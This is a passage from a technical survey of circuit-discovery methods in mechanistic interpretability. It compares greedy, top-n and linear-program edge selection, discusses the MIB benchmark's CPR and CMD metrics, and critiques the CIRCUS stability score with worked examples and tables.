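None of these rules looks for the connected circuit with the highest total score. Hanna and colleagues suspected that finding it is NP-hard, which would mean that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use an integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation in which each yes-or-no choice is a variable equal to 1 or 0:

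$$\max \sum_{e} a(e)\,x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{e} x_e \le k$$

Here $a(e)$ is the score of edge $e$, $x_e$ is 1 if the circuit includes that edge, and $k$ is the edge budget. Further constraints keep the circuit connected. An edge can be in the circuit only if both of its nodes are. The circuit must contain the input and output nodes, every node in it except the input needs an incoming edge, and every node except the output needs an outgoing one. Since edges only run forwards through the model, these constraints ensure that every edge in the circuit lies on a path from the input to the output.

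A graph with two routes is enough to distinguish the three rules. The route through node $a$ has edge scores of 4 (input to $a$) and 5 ($a$ to output), and the route through $b$ has 8 (input to $b$) and 3 ($b$ to output). The budget is two edges.

| Rule | Edges chosen | Total score after clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Top-n | input → $b$, $a$ → output | 0 (nothing connects) |
| Greedy | $a$ → output, input → $a$ | 9 |
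| Linear program | input → $b$, $b$ → output | 11 |

The greedy search first compares the two edges into the output and picks the one with a score of 5 over the one with a score of 3. It never considers the edge with a score of 8, which becomes available only once $b$ is in the circuit.

The linear program solves each budget separately, so its smaller circuits may not lie inside its larger ones, as they do with greedy selection, which only adds edges. This matters when comparing circuits of different sizes. For example, if the graph also had a separate three-edge route with a total score of 12, that route would be the best circuit for a budget of three, and it would share no edge with the best circuit for a budget of two.

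### Signed and absolute scores

An edge with a negative score works against the behaviour. Ranking by signed score puts such edges last, so it finds the parts of the model that help it perform the task, while ranking by absolute score also finds the parts that hinder it. In IOI, for example, several attention heads lower the model's preference for the correct name, and Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute score to include them.

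Suppose three components contribute 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6 to an output of 1.0, and the output is 0 when all three carry corrupted activations. Adding them in signed order gives faithfulness values of 1.2, 1.6 and 1.0. Adding them in absolute order gives 1.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The two-component circuit outperforms the full model in signed order but falls short of it in absolute order.

### Measuring the whole curve

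In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) remove the cutoff from comparisons of circuits, much as Choe and colleagues did for heat maps. A research team submits either one list of scores or a separate circuit for each of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The benchmark then measures each circuit's faithfulness $f$ with essentially the same ratio as Hanna and colleagues. It summarises the curve of faithfulness against size $k$, where $k = 1$ is the full model, in two numbers:

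$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. The benchmark estimates both from the measured circuit sizes.

The three-component example gives a curve of four points, counting the empty circuit. Each area is estimated by averaging the values at the two ends of each interval and multiplying by the interval's width of one third.

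| Ranking | Faithfulness at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0, 1.2, 1.6, 1.0 | (0.6 + 1.4 + 1.3) / 3 = 1.10 | (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.43 |
| Absolute | 0, 1.2, 0.6, 1.0 | (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.77 | (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.37 |

MIB's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, because each metric favours that ranking. A method's CPR and CMD results can therefore describe two different series of circuits.

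But an absolute ranking does not always give the better CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method can be penalised for correctly finding a component with a strong negative effect. With contributions of 0.7, −0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the absolute ranking adds the negative component second, and faithfulness drops to 0.1. Its CMD is 0.53, worse than the signed ranking's 0.40.

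CPR has the opposite weakness, because circuits score higher on it when they overshoot the model. With greedy selection, circuits in the language model Gemma-2 2B have a CPR of about 5.6 on IOI, which means that, averaged over sizes, they favour the correct name more than five times as strongly as the full model does.

Both metrics also give little weight to small circuits, because sizes up to 1% cover only a hundredth of the size axis, while the interval from 50% to 100% covers half of it. A series of circuits with zero faithfulness at every size up to 50% would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 from the straight line between the last two points. This fits Arad and colleagues' results, in which random circuits have CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75 on the language models.

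*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the weighting changes which ranking scores better. It compares two rankings for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the second recovers nothing until the circuit holds about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The second has the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD (0.05 against 0.06). Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a score that averages faithfulness over the logarithm of circuit size and counts any value above 1 as 1. On that score, the first ranking gets 0.76 and the second 0.59.

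They also used this score to compare signed and absolute rankings of attention heads across three models and five tasks. On average, signed rankings scored higher with EAP (0.53 against 0.43), EAP-IG (0.48 against 0.44) and exact patching (0.59 against 0.50). But the cap removes the penalty for overshooting, the typical fault of circuits that omit suppressing components, so these results don't show that signed rankings explain the models better.

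The choice between CPR and CMD can reverse the rankings on a leaderboard. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method whose edge-level version ranked first on MIB, with an average score of 5.6. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method's released whole-component circuits on 12 combinations of model and task. Their results imply an average CMD of about 0.92, which is worse than the 0.75 scored by a series of circuits that recovers nothing until it reaches the full model.

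### Changing only the selection step

Nikankin and colleagues entered a shared task based on MIB. They kept EAP-IG scores and changed only how they selected edges from them. They tested this on six combinations of model and task, using GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B. The tasks were IOI, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and the easy part of a set of school science questions (ARC).

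They started from the observation that some edge scores change sign with the data. Over ten samples, 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on IOI and 6.5% of Qwen's on MCQA had both positive and negative scores, excluding edges with an average score near zero. Such an edge can appear to help or hinder the task depending on which prompts the analyst drew.

Their first change, a bootstrap filter, aims to remove these edges. It draws $\tau$ resamples of the data, calculates the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of each edge's scores, and forms the interval

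$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

An edge passes if its whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or negative side. The mean then becomes its score.

The filter is more lenient than the formula suggests. In a bootstrap, $\sigma_e$ already estimates how much the score would vary from one dataset to another. Dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ gives only the uncertainty in the average of the resamples. With the ten resamples that Nikankin and colleagues used, the interval is about a third of the usual width. An edge with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has an interval from 0.004 to 0.016, so it passes a threshold of zero. But if the scores are normally distributed, about 16% of resamples will give it a negative score. The filter may still be useful in practice, but it lacks the formal guarantees that some resampling methods offer.

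The second change, the positive-negative ratio, sets a minimum share of positive edges. It first fills that share of the budget with the highest-scoring positive edges, then fills the rest by absolute score. Suppose four edges have scores of 5, −4, −3 and 2, and the budget is three. A signed ranking keeps 5, 2 and −3, and an absolute ranking keeps 5, −4 and −3. A ratio of two thirds keeps 5, 2 and −4, which retains the strongest negative edge while keeping most of the selected edges positive. The third change is the linear program, which can include the ratio as a constraint.

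Nikankin and colleagues used validation data to choose the linear program with the ratio for CMD and the linear program with the filter for CPR. The table compares these combinations with greedy selection on the public test sets.

| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, program and ratio | CPR, greedy | CPR, program and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.031 | 0.029 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.037 | 0.037 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
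| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.066 | 0.076 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.185 | 0.182 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.088 | 0.091 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, ARC | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Each combination beat greedy selection in four of the six cases, but mostly by very little. The average CMD worsened from 0.075 to 0.077 because the loss for Gemma on IOI outweighed the four gains. Average CPR rose by about 1%.

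The validation results show what each change did to CMD by itself.

| Model and task | Greedy | Filter | Ratio | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.025 | 0.285 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.065 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.140 | 0.326 | 0.148 | 0.135 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.106 | 0.125 |
| Gemma-2, ARC | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.048 |

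The filter made CMD 11 times worse for Qwen on IOI and more than doubled it in two other cases, although it lowered CMD for Gemma on IOI and MCQA. Yet it improved CPR in all six cases, by 1% to 16%. Adding the ratio to the filter cut CMD by about half in the three worst cases. Since the ratio can only increase the number of positive edges, the filtered circuits probably had too few of them and fell short of the full model's performance. The faithfulness curves would show whether this is right.

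The results for the ratio within the linear program are harder to explain. In all six cases, any minimum from 0.6 to 0.9 gave exactly the same CMD as no minimum, but lower minimums often changed the result. The formula implies the reverse, since a minimum of 30% should make no difference if the best unconstrained circuit already has 90% positive edges. The program might have dropped the constraint when it couldn't satisfy it, but Nikankin and colleagues don't mention this.

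Arad and colleagues report the entry's results on the private test sets, where it used all three changes and also covered Llama-3.1 8B. CPR was higher than the standard EAP-IG baseline's in seven of nine cases, while CMD was lower in three, equal in three and higher in three. By far the largest difference was for Llama on MCQA, where CMD rose from 0.14 to 0.45 even though CPR improved from 1.05 to 1.22. MCQA has only 110 training questions and 50 private test questions, so its results are probably noisy. Another team's entry, which averaged scores from several methods, did best on CPR, and Arad and colleagues conclude that there was "no clear winner".

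### Why a higher total score helped so little

In early experiments, the linear program achieved much higher total scores than greedy selection, but the circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to a gap between EAP-IG scores and the edges' true importance. Better optimisation can worsen the effect of such errors, because it tends to select edges whose scores are too high. If the edge from the input to $b$ in the earlier example really contributes 3 instead of 8, the program's circuit has a true total of 6 and the greedy circuit has a true total of 9.

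Even exact edge scores would not fully solve the problem, because the program adds them as if each edge acted independently. In GPT-2 small, attention heads called name movers account for much of the model's performance on IOI, and backup heads take over when an experimenter patches the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, which ranks them in the wrong order. When they also held later components at their normal values to prevent compensation, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60. A program that maximises the sum of the first kind of score would select the backups before the name movers.

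### The area does not pick a circuit

Integrating over size makes comparisons between scoring methods fairer, since no method benefits from a cutoff that happens to suit it. But explaining a behaviour requires presenting one circuit, and two methods with the same area can give quite different circuits at the chosen size. Hanna and colleagues, for instance, chose the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

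That target is also a cutoff, and its value can determine the conclusion. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained one. Both models reach 85% faithfulness with the same number of edges. The standard model's curve then flattens while the other model's keeps rising steeply, so the standard model needs a much larger circuit to approach full faithfulness. At a 95% target, the adversarially trained model has the smaller circuit, but the area under the curve favours the standard model.

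*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the list of sizes before the final evaluation, including an empty circuit as a control, and plotting results for every size. It also measures how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model answers correctly and prompts it gets wrong. A circuit with high average faithfulness can still fail to reproduce the model's mistakes, and plotting a separate curve for each group would show whether this happens at every size or only at the one the analyst chose.

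## Counting how often each edge survives across configurations

An analyst can count how many circuits of different sizes contain each edge, instead of testing each circuit separately. CIRCUS, Parekh's method for attribution graphs, does this for one prompt at a time. It needs no retraining and only one attribution run, because every configuration prunes the same graph.

### The algorithm

CIRCUS takes a list of $B$ configurations and a consensus level $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Each configuration pairs a cumulative node threshold with a cumulative edge threshold, in that order. A higher threshold keeps more, so (0.6, 0.95) prunes more than (0.9, 0.99). *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building and pruning these graphs (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), uses the same convention. Even closely related research teams don't always use the same pair. The library's example settings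 are 0.8 and 0.95, while Ameisen and colleagues use 0.8 and 0.98.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the full attribution graph once.
2. Prune it separately under each configuration. Configuration $b$ gives the view $E^{(b)}$.
3. For every edge $e$ that appears in at least one view, calculate the stability score, which is the fraction of views that contain it:

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of views containing } e}{B}$$

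4. Keep the edges with $s(e) \ge \tau$. These form the consensus circuit $C_\tau$.

Setting $\tau = 1$ keeps only the strict consensus, the edges that appear in every configuration. Lowering $\tau$ gives a larger circuit.

Parekh sorts the edges into three classes. Core edges have a score of 1, contingent edges have a score of at least 0.5 but below 1, and noise edges have a score below 0.5. Parekh recommends reporting contingent edges alongside the core as possible alternative pathways, and rejecting noise edges. An edge found in one of three views is noise under this definition, but an earlier version of the paper also considered influence and could count the edge as contingent if it was influential.

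An optional residual step enlarges the circuit when the core holds too little of the graph's total edge weight. It sets the core edges to zero, recalculates the influence of the remaining edges, and adds the most influential ones until they account for a set share of the total, for example 90%. This share is another cutoff, and the step adds edges regardless of their stability. In one example with three configurations, it enlarged a core of 625 edges to 36,350. The three views together contained only 25,478 edges, so at least 10,872 of the added edges were in none of them. Parekh also offers smaller versions of the enlarged circuit.

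### Four edges and four views

Suppose an analyst combines two node thresholds, 0.6 and 0.9, with two edge thresholds, 0.95 and 0.99. The table shows which of four edges each configuration keeps.

| Edge | (0.6, 0.95) | (0.6, 0.99) | (0.9, 0.95) | (0.9, 0.99) | $s(e)$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | kept | kept | kept | kept | 1.00 | core |
| B | – | kept | – | kept | 0.50 | contingent |
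| C | – | – | kept | kept | 0.50 | contingent |
| D | – | – | – | kept | 0.25 | noise |

The strict consensus contains only A. A consensus level of 0.5 adds B and C, and a level of 0.25 gives the union of all the views.

Edges B and C have the same $s(e)$ for different reasons, which publishing $s(e)$ alone would not show. B connects two influential nodes but has a low attribution score, so it survives only under the looser edge threshold. C has a higher attribution score but is attached to a less influential node, so it survives only under the looser node threshold.

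### Why nested views add nothing

Views are nested if each one is contained in the next, so that $E^{(1)} \subseteq E^{(2)} \subseteq \cdots \subseteq E^{(B)}$. The strict consensus, the set of edges that appear in every view, is then the tightest view, $E^{(1)}$. An edge that appears in every view must be in $E^{(1)}$, and an edge in $E^{(1)}$ must appear in every view because all of them contain $E^{(1)}$. Adding looser views therefore never changes the strict consensus.

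Lowering the consensus level doesn't help. An edge that appears in at least $m$ nested views must appear in the $m$ loosest ones, so keeping all such edges gives the $m$-th loosest view. With three nested views, for example, a level of 0.5 keeps the edges that appear in at least two, which gives the middle view.

Parekh tested the effect of omitting each of the configurations (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99) in turn. For one prompt, omitting (0.8, 0.98) or (0.9, 0.99) left the consensus at 625 edges, but omitting (0.6, 0.95) raised it to 6,917. The paper sometimes calls (0.6, 0.95) the loosest of the three, although that configuration keeps the fewest edges.

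### What crossing the thresholds achieves

Parekh's remedy is to pair a tight node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and vice versa. In the table, for example, configuration (0.6, 0.99) keeps B but not C, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps C but not B, so neither view contains the other. Parekh describes the resulting consensus as "a genuinely new set" that an analyst could not recover from any one view.

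It may be new compared with the views on the list, but a configuration that isn't on the list may still produce it. To see why, suppose that pruning nodes changes neither the edges' scores nor the score an edge needs to pass each threshold. Let $N_\nu$ be the set of edges whose two end nodes both survive the node threshold $\nu$, and let $M_\varepsilon$ be the set of edges that pass the edge threshold $\varepsilon$. The view for the configuration $(\nu, \varepsilon)$ is then $N_\nu \cap M_\varepsilon$. Loosening a threshold can only add edges, so $N_{0.6}$ lies inside $N_{0.9}$, and $M_{0.95}$ lies inside $M_{0.99}$. The two crossed views therefore share

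$$(N_{0.6} \cap M_{0.99}) \cap (N_{0.9} \cap M_{0.95}) = N_{0.6} \cap M_{0.95}$$

which is exactly the view for the single configuration (0.6, 0.95). In the four-edge example, the crossed views share only A, and (0.6, 0.95) keeps only A.

The same argument works for any number of configurations. Under this assumption, the strict consensus is the view that combines the lowest node threshold and the lowest edge threshold on the list, even if no configuration on the list pairs them.

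Parekh checks whether a consensus is trivial by comparing it with each of the $B$ views. If the view from configuration (0.6, 0.95) is not among them, this check can't detect that the consensus is identical to it. A more informative check would be to prune the graph once more with the lowest threshold of each kind and compare the result with the consensus.

The real pruning algorithm departs from the assumption because, after removing nodes, it both recalculates the total that the edge threshold refers to and rescores the edges. Only rescoring can produce a strict consensus that no single configuration gives, because it can change the order in which the edges rank. If the scores stayed the same, each configuration would still keep all the edges above some score, and the strict consensus would be the edges that survive the tightest node threshold and pass the highest of these cutoffs. A single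 configuration could produce that set too, perhaps with an edge threshold that isn't on the list.

### A consensus that no single configuration gives

A small graph shows how this can happen. The output $y$ receives 60% of its input from feature $a$ and 40% from feature $b$. Three earlier features feed these two. Feature $a$ receives 28% of its input from $x_1$, 22% from $x_2$ and 50% from $m$, while $b$ receives 45% from $x_1$ and 55% from $x_2$. Of the five features, $m$ has the least influence on the output, so a node threshold of 0.9 removes only $m$, while a threshold of 1.0 keeps all five.

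The table gives the edge scores under two crossed configurations.

| Edge | Node 0.9, edge 0.90 | Node 1.0, edge 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| $a \to y$ | 0.60, kept | 0.60, kept |
| $b \to y$ | 0.40, kept | 0.40, kept |
| $m \to a$ | not in the graph | 0.30, kept |
| $x_1 \to a$ | 0.34, kept | 0.17, kept |
| $x_2 \to a$ | 0.26, kept | 0.13, dropped |
| $x_2 \to b$ | 0.22, kept | 0.22, kept |
| $x_1 \to b$ | 0.18, dropped | 0.18, kept |

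Removing $m$ doubles the scores of $a$'s other two inputs, which lifts them above the inputs to $b$. The strict consensus consists of the edges $a \to y$, $b \to y$, $x_1 \to a$ and $x_2 \to b$.

No single configuration gives this set. Without $m$, the edge $x_2 \to a$ ranks above $x_2 \to b$, so any view that contains $x_2 \to b$ also contains $x_2 \to a$. With $m$, the edge $x_1 \to b$ ranks above $x_1 \to a$, so any view that contains $x_1 \to a$ also contains $x_1 \to b$. A node threshold tight enough to remove another feature would remove $x_1$, and the edge $x_1 \to a$ with it.

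This consensus is new, but not necessarily a better explanation. It omits $m$, which supplies half of $a$'s input. It also keeps $x_1 \to a$ but drops $x_1 \to b$, which has a slightly higher score in the full graph.

Rescoring can also leave the consensus disconnected. In the second version of the earlier pruning example, where the node threshold determined which input to $b$ survived, the two views share the edge from $b$ to the output but no edge into $b$. The CIRCUS algorithm has no clean-up step for this, so the consensus would include $b$ without showing what activates it.

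### The stability score on a full grid

For a finer scale of scores, Parekh combines five node thresholds with five edge thresholds to make a grid of 25 configurations. Suppose again that node pruning changes neither the edge scores nor their cutoffs. If a grid has $J$ node thresholds, of which $j(e)$ keep both ends of edge $e$, and $K$ edge thresholds, of which $k(e)$ keep the edge itself, then exactly $j(e) \times k(e)$ configurations keep the edge. The stability score is therefore

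$$s(e) = \frac{j(e)}{J} \times \frac{k(e)}{K}$$

The four-edge example is a grid of this kind with two node thresholds and two edge thresholds. Both node thresholds keep the endpoints of B, but only one edge threshold keeps B, so its score is $1 \times \tfrac12 = 0.5$. D's score is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.25$.

The first factor depends on the rank of the edge's less influential end among the nodes, and the second on the edge's rank among the edges. The stability score thus combines two influence rankings into a single, coarser number, so it is unsurprising that Parekh found higher average influence among the more stable edges.

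The formula can also be used to test the assumption behind it. If the assumption holds on a five-by-five grid, $s(e)$ must be a product of two whole numbers from 0 to 5, divided by 25, so it could be 6/25 or 8/25 but not 7/25 or 24/25. Any edge with an impossible value of $s(e)$ would show that node pruning had changed the edge scores or their cutoffs. A researcher could count such edges without running the model again.

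At consensus levels below 1, the result can differ from every single configuration even without rescoring. Suppose the four edges first appear at these thresholds:

| Edge | Lowest node threshold that keeps both ends | Lowest edge threshold that keeps the edge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.96 |

These values are consistent with the four earlier views. A consensus level of 0.5 keeps A, B and C. A single configuration that kept both B and C would need a node threshold of at least 0.80 and an edge threshold of at least 0.97, so it would also keep D.

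It isn't clear that D should be left out. It appears at a lower node threshold than C and a lower edge threshold than B. Its score is low because it is absent at both the tighter node threshold and the tighter edge threshold, which the analyst chose. If the tighter node threshold were 0.77 instead of 0.6, D would score 0.5 and count as contingent.

### How the list of configurations changes the classes

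Adding configurations to the list can move an edge into another class, even if none are removed. For example, the analyst might add three loose configurations, (0.9, 0.995), (0.95, 0.99) and (0.95, 0.995), each of which keeps all four edges, or one tight configuration, (0.4, 0.95), which keeps none of them.

| Edge | Original four | With three loose ones added | With one tight one added |
|---|---|---|---|
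| A | 1.00, core | 1.00, core | 0.80, contingent |
| B | 0.50, contingent | 0.71, contingent | 0.40, noise |
| C | 0.50, contingent | 0.71, contingent | 0.40, noise |
| D | 0.25, noise | 0.57, contingent | 0.20, noise |

With the loose configurations, D counts as a contingent edge instead of noise. With the tight one, no edge counts as core, and B and C count as noise. All three columns use the same model, prompt and attribution graph.

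Adding a configuration can never enlarge the strict consensus core, because an edge must survive every configuration to be included. The tightest settings therefore matter most for the core, while the balance of tight and loose settings determines the other two classes. In Parekh's example, replacing the three configurations with (0.65, 0.94), (0.82, 0.97) and (0.92, 0.995) increased the core from 625 to 887 edges.

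An edge's stability score also depends on how the analyst pairs node thresholds with edge thresholds. Suppose there are five of each, and the edge passes the three loosest edge thresholds while its ends survive the four loosest node thresholds. If edge scores and cutoffs don't change, three ways of combining the same ten thresholds give three different stability scores.

| Combination | Configurations | Containing the edge | $s(e)$ | Class |
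|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested (tightest with tightest, and so on) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | contingent |
| Full grid | 25 | 12 | 0.48 | noise |
| Crossed (tightest with loosest, and so on) | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | noise |

Statisticians face the same difficulty in multiverse analysis, which repeats a data analysis under many defensible combinations of choices. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) formalizes the method using a finite set of combinations, which the researcher usually chooses beforehand, and treats the set as fixed rather than random. CIRCUS treats its configurations the same way.

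Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that the results can mislead if the alternatives are not interchangeable, because poorly justified analyses can hide a meaningful effect. They distinguish choices whose options are equivalent in principle, choices whose options are not, and choices where the researcher can't tell. In the last case, they recommend treating the analysis as exploratory.

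Pruning thresholds probably belong in that last category. A node threshold of 0.6 gives a coarser picture than one of 0.9, and it is unclear whether an explanation should have to survive both. Del Giudice and Gangestad also note that researchers have little guidance on judging whether alternatives are equally reasonable. An analyst using CIRCUS should at least choose the configurations before looking at the results, and publish the list with the scores.

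### Why the score is not a probability

A stability score of 0.8 means that 80% of the chosen configurations kept the edge, not that the edge has an 80% chance of being real. Parekh compares the score to a Bayesian posterior inclusion probability, but acknowledges that the score lacks the formal guarantees and describes only the chosen family of configurations.

Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, define the posterior inclusion probability of a variable $i$ as the total probability of all the models that contain it, given the data $\mathbf{y}$:

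$$p_i = \sum_{\text{models } M \text{ containing } i} P(M \mid \mathbf{y})$$

A model's probability depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it accounts for the data. Suppose two models are equally plausible beforehand, only one contains the variable, and the data are nine times as probable under that one. The variable's inclusion probability is then 0.9. Counting models the way CIRCUS counts configurations would give 0.5, because each model would have the same weight regardless of the data.

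Statisticians often estimate $p_i$ by counting too. They run a random search through the possible models and record the fraction of the time that the variable is present. This fraction resembles a stability score, but the search visits each model in proportion to its probability given the data, whereas in CIRCUS the analyst decides how often each kind of configuration appears.

Barbieri and Berger also use one half as a cutoff, keeping the variables with an inclusion probability of at least 0.5. They prove that this cutoff selects the best single model for prediction in certain linear regression problems, under conditions they describe as fairly severe. Their proof doesn't justify Parekh's boundary between contingent and noise edges, because $s(e)$ is not an inclusion probability.

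The score also cannot show whether an edge exists. An edge that CIRCUS labels as noise still contributes to its target's input, though the contribution may be too small to matter, or one of the edge's ends may have little influence on the output. The label "noise" is misleading because nothing in the procedure is random. CIRCUS adapts stability selection, which counts how often a method selects a variable on random subsamples of the data, but it replaces the subsamples with settings chosen by hand.

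Errors in the attribution graph can also receive high scores. If the transcoder misrepresents what the model does and this produces a large edge, every configuration may keep that edge. The 25 configurations are all views of the same graph, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The earlier version of the paper states that stability measures agreement between configurations, not causal correctness.

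### The case for using it

Parekh's main argument is that readers cannot tell from a single pruned graph which edges depend on the analyst's thresholds. In the four-edge example, a reader who sees only the graph for (0.9, 0.99) would think D is as robust as A. The stability scores show that D appears only at the loosest of the four settings.

This allows the analyst to abstain from making claims about edges that depend on the threshold. Parekh likens this to selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer when its uncertainty is too high. The drawback is that an edge can depend on the threshold and still carry a large part of the computation, as the example with $m$ shows. Reporting the contingent edges separately lets readers see what the core leaves out.

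The method also adds little running time. Pruning the graph repeatedly and building the consensus took Parekh 0.19 seconds on top of the attribution run, an increase of 5.5%. In the earlier version of the paper, Parekh accepts that one pruned graph may be enough if the application dictates the threshold, and recommends CIRCUS mainly when the choice is uncertain.

A blog post by Parekh, in *The Parliament in the Model*, makes the stronger claim that stability scores show where the model's computation is ambiguous, with low scores marking the parts that are redundant, context-dependent or method-sensitive. The post describes varying the attribution method and the set of examples as well as the threshold, but the paper varies only the thresholds, so its low scores are weak evidence of redundancy. D's score is low because of where D falls in two rankings, and it would be just as low if the model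 had no other route to the answer.

In a later abstract, Parekh proposes flagging model outputs for human review based on the share of the graph's influence that the consensus retains, not on the stability of individual edges.

If rescoring rarely changes the order of the edges, an analyst could avoid the dependence on the grid by publishing the two thresholds at which each edge first appears. D's values would be 0.75 and 0.96 whatever other configurations the analyst tried, and readers could calculate its stability score for any list of configurations they considered reasonable. If rescoring does change the order, an edge may appear at one node threshold, disappear at a looser one and return at a still looser one. Because such an edge has no single entry point, a list of the configurations that keep it would be more informative than the count.

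## Experiments on consensus circuits

Parekh tested CIRCUS on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B with 50 prompts and Llama-3.2-1B with 20. The prompts were short factual completions, such as "The capital of France is". The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all views, and their nodes affected the output more than control nodes did. However, a single tightly pruned graph retained about as much influence, and the reported influence figures don't fit the paper's definition.

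### Four families of configurations

One family has three nested configurations, from (0.6, 0.95) to (0.9, 0.99). Two more, with five and nine configurations, cross the node and edge thresholds. The last family contains the 25 configurations of the five-by-five grid.

For one prompt, the three nested views have 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges, so their union has about 41 times as many edges as their strict consensus, the tightest view.

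With nine crossed configurations, the mean Jaccard index between pairs of views was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Parekh takes this as confirmation that the views are diverse. But the three nested views differ so much in size that their mean index is only 0.13, even though each contains the one before it, so a low index doesn't show that crossing the thresholds produced different views.

### Influence retained

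The main measure is influence retained (IR). For a set of edges $S$ in a full graph $E$ with edge weights $w_e$, the paper defines it as

$$\text{IR}(S) = \frac{\sum_{e \in S} |w_e|}{\sum_{e \in E} |w_e|}$$

If a graph has four edges with weights of 5, 3, −1 and 1, for example, the first two have an IR of 0.8.

Parekh compared the strict consensus with two baselines that have the same number of edges. The influence-ranked baseline takes the most influential edges in the union. The random baseline draws edges uniformly from the union, and its score is the average of ten draws. The table shows the mean IR of the consensus and the number of prompts on which it beat each baseline. The last column gives the number of prompts on which the consensus equaled one of the views.

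| Model | Configurations | IR | Beat influence-ranked | Beat random | Identical to a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3 nested | 0.817 | 50/50 | 37/50 | 50/50 |
| Gemma | 5 crossed | 0.822 | 30/50 | 20/50 | 3/50 |
| Gemma | 9 crossed | 0.808 | 47/50 | 37/50 | 8/50 |
| Llama | 3 nested | 0.886 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Llama | 5 crossed | 0.883 | 16/20 | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| Llama | 9 crossed | 0.892 | 19/20 | 20/20 | 0/20 |

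The consensus did well on Llama but less consistently on Gemma. With five crossed configurations, it beat random edges on only 20 of 50 Gemma prompts. Coin tosses would give 20 or fewer wins about one time in ten, so this isn't clear evidence that the consensus was worse than random, but it's no evidence that it was better.

The Gemma results are also hard to reconcile with the definition of IR. If the union is 40 times larger than the consensus, a random set of edges the size of the consensus should hold about one fortieth of the union's total weight. Its IR would then be at most about 0.025, so it should almost never match the consensus, whose IR averages 0.81. Yet with nine configurations, the consensus failed to beat random edges on 13 prompts.

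The reported scores therefore can't be simple sums of absolute weights. Parekh may have recalculated influence inside each smaller graph after normalising its edges again. If a node's inputs have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a circuit keeps only the third, normalisation raises its share from 0.2 to 1, so even a poor selection of edges can score well. The earlier version of the paper gives some support for this reading, because it describes an experiment that sets one edge to zero and recalculates the graph's total influence, which would be unnecessary if the total were a sum of weights.

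Whatever IR measures exactly, a value of 0.8 is not good evidence that the consensus holds 80% of the graph's total edge weight. The consensus's wins over the influence-ranked baseline are also puzzling, because if IR is a sum of absolute weights, no set of edges can have a higher IR than the same number of the heaviest edges. The consensus could win only if the baseline ranked edges by something other than weight, or if IR measures something else.

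### Larger circuits retain more

IR rises with the size of the circuit, but slowly. Parekh gives these figures for circuits selected from one graph in several ways:

| Circuit | Edges | IR |
|---|---|---|
| In all 25 grid views | 180 | 0.72 |
| In all 3 nested views | 625 | 0.78 |
| In at least half of the grid views | 1,588 | 0.82 |
| In the two looser nested views | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| In at least a fifth of the grid views | 8,178 | 0.90 |
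| Nested core after the residual step | 36,350 | 0.96 |

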